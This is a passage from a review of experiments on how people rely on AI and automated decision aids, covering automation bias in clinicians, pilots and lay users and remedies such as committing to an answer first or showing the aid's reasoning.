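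Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much.

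The reanalysis also finds that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their accuracy very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their accuracy far more. To see how both can be true, suppose a student and the AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 40, the student is right on another 40, and neither is right on the remaining 20.

| | AI right | Student right | Neither right | Total |
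|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Student adopts the AI's answer | 28 | 22 | 12 | 62 |
| Final answer correct | 28 | 18 | 0 | 46 |

The baseline is 40 correct answers, which the student would get by always following the same source. A perfect chooser would get 80, siding with the AI between 40 and 60 times, depending on what she did when neither source was right. The student sides with it 62 times. Someone who sided with it that often could still get 78, so the student loses 2 correct answers by relying on the AI too often. She loses another 32 by choosing poorly when to side with it.

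The student would gain almost nothing if she adopted 50 of the AI's answers instead of 62 but got no better at choosing which ones to adopt. By the usual measure, however, she looks over-reliant, because she accepted 34 wrong answers from the AI and rejected only 12 right ones.

But the benchmark in the main reanalysis is very demanding. Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's data as if they were the whole truth, so their rational decision maker in effect knows which source is right on each question. Nobody taking the test could know that, so part of the discrimination loss must come from ordinary uncertainty that no explanation could remove. They also calculated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. The finding that people lost more by relying on the aid on the wrong occasions than by relying on it too much or too little overall therefore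 seems sound, but how much of the loss they could realistically have avoided is less certain.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than people that even a perfect combination of their judgments would barely have improved on the AI alone. Researchers can see this by comparing performance with the baseline and benchmark before they blame participants for failing to beat the AI.

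The remaining reanalysis uses a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people recognise when the AI was wrong.

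### Can people both underuse and overtrust an aid?

The dot experiments seem to contradict the evidence on commission errors. Skitka's students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong directives, and nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave an aid of similar quality to Skitka's about half the optimal weight.

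Part of the contradiction arises because researchers count commission errors only when the aid is wrong but measure underuse over all cases, so one person can show both. The sluggish pilot underuses her alarm, yet she still follows it 22 times in 1,000 cases when it is wrong, and in about 12 of those her unaided judgement would have been correct.

The studies also differ in what counts as the best possible use of the aid. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they should have followed the gauges every time. In the dot task, even an ideal user would have followed most of the aid's wrong answers.

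These points explain why both findings can be true, but not why people relied too little on the aid in the dot task and too much in the flight task. One interpretation is that people give too much weight to the evidence in front of them and too little to evidence they have to seek out. In the dot task, participants had nothing else to attend to but the image. They could hardly answer without forming an impression of it, and they gave that impression too much weight. In the flight task, the aid's message was the most prominent evidence, and students had to check the gauge while steering. If they never checked it, it could not affect their decision, however reliable it was.

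The life-support experiments fit this interpretation if paying attention to information matters more than having access to it. Many of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it, but most of those asked could not recall them correctly. The air traffic results also fit, because participants had to watch the aircraft to form a judgement and followed the wrong advice only about a quarter of the time.

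The icing study is harder to explain. Pilots could feel the aircraft shaking, yet when the aid was wrong they stalled in 89 percent of cases. They were busy flying an approach, so they may have paid little attention to the shaking, but nobody measured their attention. Alternatively, people may treat most aids as moderately good, whatever their true quality. They would then overuse a 70 percent reliable icing aid and underuse a 93 percent reliable dot aid. But that cannot explain the flight task, where students underestimated the aid, knew that the gauges were perfect and followed the aid anyway.

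None of these experiments tested the interpretation directly, because they differed from one another in too many ways. A proper test would use one aid and one task, and separately vary whether the other evidence is visible or requires a click, and whether it is decisive or only suggestive. Half of the participants could also do a second task that competes for their attention. The researchers would record eye movements as well as clicks, and count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

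If this interpretation is right, people will underuse the aid when suggestive evidence is in plain view, and will follow wrong advice when they have to click to see decisive evidence. The interpretation would be doubtful if people often sided with the aid against decisive evidence they had demonstrably taken in, or if they rejected good advice just as often when they had looked at nothing else.

It also predicts that some participants in the dot task would do better if they had to press a key to see the image. They would stop bothering to look and would copy the aid instead, and their accuracy should rise from about 90 percent toward 93 because they would no longer have an impression of their own to overrate.

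## What do clinicians and other users do when AI advice contradicts their judgement?

When an AI's estimate of how much of a tissue sample is tumour differs from a pathologist's, researchers can see how she handles the conflict by comparing her final estimate with the one she recorded before seeing the AI's.

### Counting changes of decision

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* includes over-reliance, as defined earlier, in a scheme of four outcomes for cases where either the person's first judgement or the advice is right, but not both.

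| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two percentages summarise the results. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often they give up a wrong answer when the advice is right. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100 percent on both.

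The scheme leaves out cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, from which researchers can infer nothing about reliance. There can be many such cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly, only two diagnoses are possible, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68 patients before she sees any advice. If she then switches in half of the 32 disagreements, chosen at random, her final decisions will match the AI's 84 times. A researcher who saw only the 84 matches could not tell that 68 of them would have occurred without the advice. Knowing her accuracy wouldn't help either, since she would be right about 80 times whether she ignored the AI, copied it or switched at random.

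Some studies define automation bias more loosely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted it whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This definition also includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

The source of the advice also matters. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 15 used a working AI and 7 used simulated advice, which researchers write themselves and present as an AI's. Researchers can choose which cases the simulated advice gets wrong, whereas a working AI tends to fail on cases that are hard for it. Those cases may also be hard for people, who then have fewer right answers to give up. People may therefore change right answers to wrong ones more often when the errors are simulated,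 even if they treat both kinds of advice the same way.

### Pathologists and a working AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts used a working AI that was not in clinical service. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimates in view. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI was an object detector trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest.

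The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. When the experts sided with the AI against their first estimate, they changed from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7 percent, which is the 38 cases where experts gave up a right first estimate to follow wrong advice, divided by all 560 aided estimates. This understates how often experts followed wrong advice when their first estimate was right, because many of the 560 did not combine a right first estimate with wrong advice. The rate would be 38 percent if 100 of them did, and 13 percent if 300 did.

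Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who puts a borderline sample at 23 percent one day might put it at 27 percent two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study cannot show how often this happened.

The experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice could account for part of this, because the round with AI always came second. A more accurate estimate can also lead to a worse decision. If the true figure is 24 percent, moving from 20 to 27 brings the estimate closer to the truth but puts it on the wrong side of the threshold.

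In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The paper calls this an *anchoring effect*, meaning that the AI's estimate pulled the experts' judgement toward it. But a rational person would give about equal weight to her own estimate and that of an equally good, independent adviser. The model may also exaggerate the AI's influence, because an expert who ignored the AI but looked at the image more carefully the second time would tend to move toward the truth, and so toward any AI estimate that was roughly right.

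The experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. This too could be sensible, since their own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. They changed from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The paper reports that the mean error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but if the cases are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

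More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts with higher confidence after seeing the AI's estimate relied on it more. The study does not show whether confidence led them to adopt the advice or whether they became confident because they had adopted a figure that looked authoritative.

### Planted errors in mammography

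In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong | Combined accuracy on 40 cases |
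|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column, which is not from the study, weights the other two by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions, assuming that the percentages cover only those 40 cases. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that, and the most experienced group scored barely higher. The inexperienced radiologists departed from about one correct suggestion in five, so they did not follow the suggestions blindly. But their departures gained them little, because they rarely gave the right answer when the suggestion was wrong.

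The fall from 80 to 20 percent does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not compare these results with readings made without the AI. Radiologists might have found some of the 12 mammograms difficult anyway. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer.

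The direction of the errors is better evidence that the suggestions themselves had an influence. When a suggestion was too high, the inexperienced group's average score for bias toward it was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) provides the missing comparison in a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group probably had only three readers, so one credulous or stubborn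 reader could account for much of the difference. Still, both studies found that false warnings influenced inexperienced readers most.

AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press article in AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median hit rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that many of the omission errors began with readers not looking at the cancer.

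### False alerts and missing alerts in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of error against a proper control. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each list of requested medicines included exactly one that was dangerous for that patient.

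For three patients, students had no alerts. For another three, the system correctly warned of the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers had told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts in a built-in drug reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed.

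| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented about five sixths of the omission errors. Incorrect alerts made omissions much more common and led students to withhold a safe medicine in nearly two thirds of cases. Because students had no alerts for some patients, researchers can attribute most of these commission errors to the false warnings.

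Whether such a system is worth installing depends partly on how often its alerts fail. If every error counts equally, students made about 0.57 of these errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones. The alerts would therefore reduce errors overall if they failed in this way for fewer than about one patient in three. If only missed dangers count, the alerts would help at failure rates below about 59 percent. Both figures assume that students would respond to the alerts the same way whatever the failure rate.

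Students given incorrect alerts often missed the dangerous medicine even after opening the drug reference. The researchers also tested interruptions, which appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. In the interrupted cases with incorrect alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, so they had opened the reference at least once, yet 79 percent of those 116 missed the dangerous medicine. With no alerts, only 84 students triggered the interruption. The incorrect alert may have prompted students to look up the medicine it named and leave the dangerous one unchecked.

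Neither interruptions nor complexity had a detectable effect on errors. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 79 percent of simple cases with incorrect alerts, whether or not the researchers interrupted them. In complex cases, which had eight medicines instead of three and nearly three times as much patient information, they missed it 75 percent of the time. False alerts led to slightly fewer commission errors in the interrupted and complex cases, but these differences could also be due to chance.

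The students had no competing task apart from the brief interruptions, so their errors fit Lyell and Coiera's review, which found automation bias in tasks done one at a time. The results do not rule out an effect of workload. The students missed about half of the dangerous medicines even in simple cases without alerts, so these cases may already have been hard enough to make relying on alerts attractive.

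### Radiologists who gave a good AI too little weight

The studies of planted errors suggest that clinicians defer to AI too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger experiment. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a working model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality, and the experimenters did not alter its answers.

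Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five specialists, which is a reasonable standard but doesn't prove what was wrong with the patient.

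The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked, since clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out on average. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality and did harm when it gave a middling one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality less accurate. A rational person with correct beliefs about the AI could not do worse on average for seeing its predictions, since she could ignore the doubtful ones.

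Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a modified form of Bayes' theorem:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from one's own reading).

A rational radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the AI's output is in patients with and without the abnormality, given what the radiologist has already seen. *Automation bias* in this model means *b* is greater than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to her own reading. *Automation neglect* means *b* is less than *d*. The best-fitting version of the model has automation neglect.

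Another error is *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. The AI and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so a faint shadow can raise both of their estimates. If the radiologist treats the AI's output as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

An example with invented numbers shows how these errors interact. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20 percent chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, but only 1.5 times as likely among patients with a shadow like the one she has already noticed.

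| How she uses the AI's output | Calculation of the odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1/4 | 20% |
| Uses it correctly | 1.5 × 1/4 | 27% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives it half weight | √1.5 × 1/4 | 23% |
| Forgets the overlap and gives it full weight | 4 × 1/4 | 50% |
| Forgets the overlap and gives it half weight | √4 × 1/4 | 33% |

If the clinician treats patients whenever the chance exceeds 30 percent, she should not treat this one. If her only error is giving the AI's output half weight, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any resulting change in her decision is an improvement. If she also forgets the overlap between the AI's output and her own reading, she adjusts too far and treats the patient. Seeing the AI's output then turns a correct decision into a wrong one, even though she gives it less weight than her own reading.

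This explanation fits the data, but that does not prove that radiologists reason this way. The model describes how their answers with the AI relate to their answers without it, and other mental processes could produce the same relationship. The finding that radiologists did not benefit from the AI is more certain than the explanation for it. The finding held when the researchers changed how they constructed the specialists' verdict, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

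The results differ from those of Dratsch and colleagues partly because the researchers examined different sets of cases. A radiologist who gives an AI too little weight overall can still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong, as the sluggish pilot did in the worked example. The advice also took different forms. A radiologist can adopt a suggested BI-RADS category as it stands, but she has to combine a probability of 40 percent with her own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues also described the AI's record to participants and showed them 50 examples of its output, so their radiologists had more information for judging it than a run of ten correct suggestions provides.

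### Lay users and a biased adviser

Non-experts have weaker judgement to weigh against an AI's advice, but they may still notice when the advice looks strange. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people in the United Kingdom decided whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease. They diagnosed each patient before and after seeing advice from one of two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often.

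The researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both gave correct advice half the time, but participants treated the two models very differently.

| | Balanced model | Model biased toward dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

The paper suggests that people detected the bias and stopped relying on the model, even when it was right. That may be true, but the instructions also gave participants a reason to reject dengue diagnoses, because they described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. In the test, however, patients with dengue made up about a third of the balanced model's cases and a larger share of the biased model's. A participant who relied on the stated base rate would have rejected many correct dengue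 diagnoses and scored badly as a result.

Participants did not resist the biased model completely. Its advice made them more likely to choose dengue, and over the 60 trials they also chose it more often before seeing the advice. The paper interprets this as an AI's bias making a human bias worse. Alternatively, participants may have concluded from the repeated dengue diagnoses that these patients came from somewhere with an outbreak. Under either explanation, advice can affect later judgements that people make on their own, so once someone has worked with an AI for a while, their first answer is not purely their unaided opinion.

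In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured people's reliance on an AI tool before they saw what it would produce for them. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. They planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

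The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration and did not mind risk or effort, they should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They therefore undervalued the good tool far more than the poor one, much as people in the dot experiments underused the most accurate aids. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so they may have expected less success than they had seen. That could explain why bids were low, but only part of why they varied so little. Ten examples are also a small sample, and people may have relied partly on what they already believed about AI.

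The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants may have cared mainly about how often the tool failed, or may not have noticed which diagrams it failed on.

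### AI in the care of real patients

None of these experiments affected a patient's treatment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the strongest evidence of benefit from AI assistance comes from trials in real screening programmes. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two readers. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and the total reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI support.

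The trial found no sign that the extra detections came with more missed cancers or more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

AI can improve a radiologist's overall performance even if she does much worse when it misses a cancer. Suppose she detects 71 percent of cancers on her own, as in the eye-tracking study, and 39 percent of those that the AI misses. If the AI marks 90 percent of cancers and she detects 80 percent of the marked ones, she will detect about 76 percent overall. The 90 and 80 percent figures are invented, but the example shows why nobody can infer a system's net effect from its worst cases. Similarly, MASAI shows that the whole arrangement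 worked well, but not what the readers did when they disagreed with the AI.

Sánchez describes a trial of AI in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI that marked the live video with places to look raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40 to 55 percent. The doctor can check a mark almost immediately because its location is on the screen, and a false mark mostly means a second look at healthy tissue.

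Long-term use of AI may weaken the judgement people need when it is wrong. In another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had used it routinely. The study compared periods before and after this use, so differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics could also explain the fall. If the effect is real, doctors would have more reason to defer to the AI over time because their own readings would be less reliable, but they would also catch fewer of its errors.

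### Wrong advice from a language model

A written diagnosis with reasons gives a doctor more to be persuaded by than a mark on an image does. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of language-model help with open-ended diagnosis. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians apparently gained almost nothing from having access to it. They may have rejected its good answers, or they may never have got them, since the model's score could depend on how someone phrased the questions.

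In another trial that the review discusses, erroneous advice from a language model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. This is not very surprising, because a physician can know that language models make mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. The life-support students likewise seem to have learned less from a warning than from seeing their aid fail.

Sánchez treats the evidence of harm from AI advice as preliminary, partly because some trials lack a comparison group that gets no advice. In the prescribing experiment, the share of dangerous medicines that students missed was 70 percentage points higher with incorrect alerts than with correct ones, but only 29 points higher than with no alerts. Comparing wrong advice only with right advice therefore overstates the harm, because the difference includes the loss of useful help.

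### What a fluent explanation adds

An explanation can help a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis if it gives reasons that she can check. If a language model recommends treatment because the patient's potassium is low, she knows to check the blood test. But an explanation can also just restate the conclusion in confident medical language, which gives her no new evidence.

An explanation should raise a user's confidence only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise her confidence only from 80 to 81 percent. Suppose instead that she checks the stated facts and finds a false one in 60 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. She can then be about 90 percent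 confident in an answer if she finds no false facts, but only 25 percent confident if she finds one.

A clinician given AI advice may feel 90 percent confident without having checked anything. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) offers some evidence of this, although its AI gave a level of suspicion without written explanations. Radiology residents reread mammograms with the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn attention to a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The residents may not have known their real reasons, but their answers are consistent with advice sometimes reassuring people without making them look again.

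Showing the reasons for an AI's advice helps only if people have the time and skill to check them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the display marked the cells the AI had detected, so experts could in principle see when it had mistaken healthy cells for tumour cells. They still changed a right judgement to a wrong one 38 times, and their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Nobody used the AI without this display, so it is unclear whether the display prevented other errors or merely made the AI's figure seem more credible.

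None of these studies compared the same wrong diagnosis given in three forms: alone, with reasons people could check, and with equally fluent reasons they could not check. Researchers would need that comparison to isolate the effect of fluency. If the uncheckable reasons led people to change more right answers to wrong ones than the bare diagnosis did, the fluency would be harmful.

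## What helps people reject wrong advice and keep the right advice?

People who ignore an aid avoid its wrong advice, but they also lose the benefit of its right advice. A remedy for over-reliance therefore helps only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes, but many studies report only the mistakes it prevents.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose an aid recommends one of two answers and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. After a training course, its users become more suspicious of it.

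| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Follow wrong advice (100 cases) | 60 | 45 |
| Reject right advice (900 cases) | 45 | 90 |
| Total errors | 105 | 135 |

The course prevents 15 commission errors but lowers accuracy from 89.5 to 86.5 percent. Rejection rises by 15 points for wrong advice and only 5 for right advice, but right advice is nine times as common, so the course causes three times as many errors as it prevents. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice were more than three times as bad as rejecting right advice.

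The course doesn't make these users better at telling right advice from wrong. Their sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.4) is almost the same before and after it, and only their criterion, or how readily they accept advice, has changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines appropriate reliance as requiring people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which this course doesn't teach.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests extra clicks and disclaimers, which slow people down and make them rely less on AI output. That helps only if the output they stop relying on is mostly wrong. The participants in the dot experiments already relied too little on a good aid, so trusting it even less would have made them less accurate.

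### A second person and three kinds of training

Skitka tested several remedies in her flight task with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives over four simulated flights. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

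The crews (counting a lone student as a crew) also received different training. A third were told that they could check the aid's directives, and another third that they must. The remaining third were also told that they must check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

Crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives on average, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people each overlooked 54 percent of the wrong directives independently, both would overlook only 29 percent, so a pair would follow fewer than two of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. *Social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard in a group, may explain why pairs did no better. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons themselves,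 so they had to notice a mistake and then persuade the pilot.

The "Verify" prompt made no difference either. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so students could not use it to tell which ones to doubt.

Only the training affected commission errors. Crews followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives with normal training, 3.31 when they were told that they must check, and 2.59 when they were also taught about the two kinds of error. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

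The evidence for this training is weaker than the NASA report suggests. The report gives a test statistic of 12.8 for the difference among the three groups, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. But the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 measures what learning about the errors adds to an instruction to check, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

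Skitka also did not report how the training affected responses to right directives. If the four flights had about 50 events, half as many as the eight flights in her earlier experiment, the aid gave about 38 right directives. Mishandling another 3 percent of those 38 would cancel out the 1.25 errors that the best training prevented. Students who checked the gauges had no reason to reject right directives, because the gauges were always correct, but checking takes time, and a gauge event lasted only ten seconds. The training probably helped overall, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

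### Answering before the aid does

Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the aid's. Many real systems show the aid's judgement first. With RisCanvi, which assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, officials see the assessment and then confirm or change it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with 150 people from Spain.

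Each participant read about three criminal cases. Each case had seven testimonies, which all pointed either to guilt or to innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group judged each case before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other group judged it afterwards.

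| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgements correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Correct after confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 43% | 34% |

In the top row, the group that judged first had not yet seen the AI's assessment. The row therefore shows how badly a wrong assessment misled the other group, not whether judging first protects people once they see the AI's answer. The bottom row is the fairer comparison, and its difference could easily be chance. In the group that judged first, correct answers fell from 49 of 74 to 32 of 74 after people saw the wrong assessment.

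Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment unchanged, and 58 corrected it. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". They seem to have compromised between the testimonies and the AI, which is understandable because nobody had told them how reliable the AI was.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer testimonies, had similar results. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Among participants who judged first, 21 percent accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24 percent of those who saw the AI's assessment first. About 30 percent of each group were correct in all three of those cases when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment.

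In the second experiment, seeing a wrong AI assessment before judging moved people's own judgements 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction on a 100-point scale. Seeing a right one first moved them only 2 to 4 points in the right direction, which was not a significant difference. The testimonies were so clear that people needed little help. Agudo and colleagues compared the answers people gave while viewing wrong assessments but not those they gave while viewing right ones, so it is unclear whether judging first made people reject right assessments more often.

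Other experiments have been more favourable to having people answer before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less often than people who saw its answer from the start. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. This finding is more useful because overall accuracy also reflects any right advice that people reject.

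*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three interventions meant to make them think before accepting an AI's recommendation failed to reduce bias, especially among those who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

These mixed results would make sense if answering first mainly changes how much people rely on an aid, as Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the arrest predictions suggested. If so, answering first should help where people follow an aid too readily and hurt where they already give it too little weight.

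Answering first also takes time, even in the many cases where the aid is right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the interventions that most reduced over-reliance were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. People who resent the extra step may enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, and then have no real judgement of their own to compare with it.

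Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, an AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. The first person would then not have to choose between her own judgment and the AI's, but the process could be expensive where disagreements are common.

### Showing the aid's reasons or its confidence

Designers can change what people see with the aid's advice, instead of when they see the advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested two additions: the aid's reasoning and its confidence in each recommendation.

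The 131 students in the experiment each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. They had to compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, give each factor its stated weight, and adjust for conditions marked on a map, such as rain. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time.

For half of the missions, the aid showed only how it had weighted the factors. For the other half, it also showed graphs of the scores it had calculated and symbols for the conditions it had included. Its wrong recommendations came from leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, so students could find the mistake by comparing the graphs with the map.

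| | Weights only | Full working |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The overall accuracy figures are calculated from the two rows above them. The acceptance rates for right advice are swapped in one of the paper's tables, but the paper's text and its more detailed table support the figures here.

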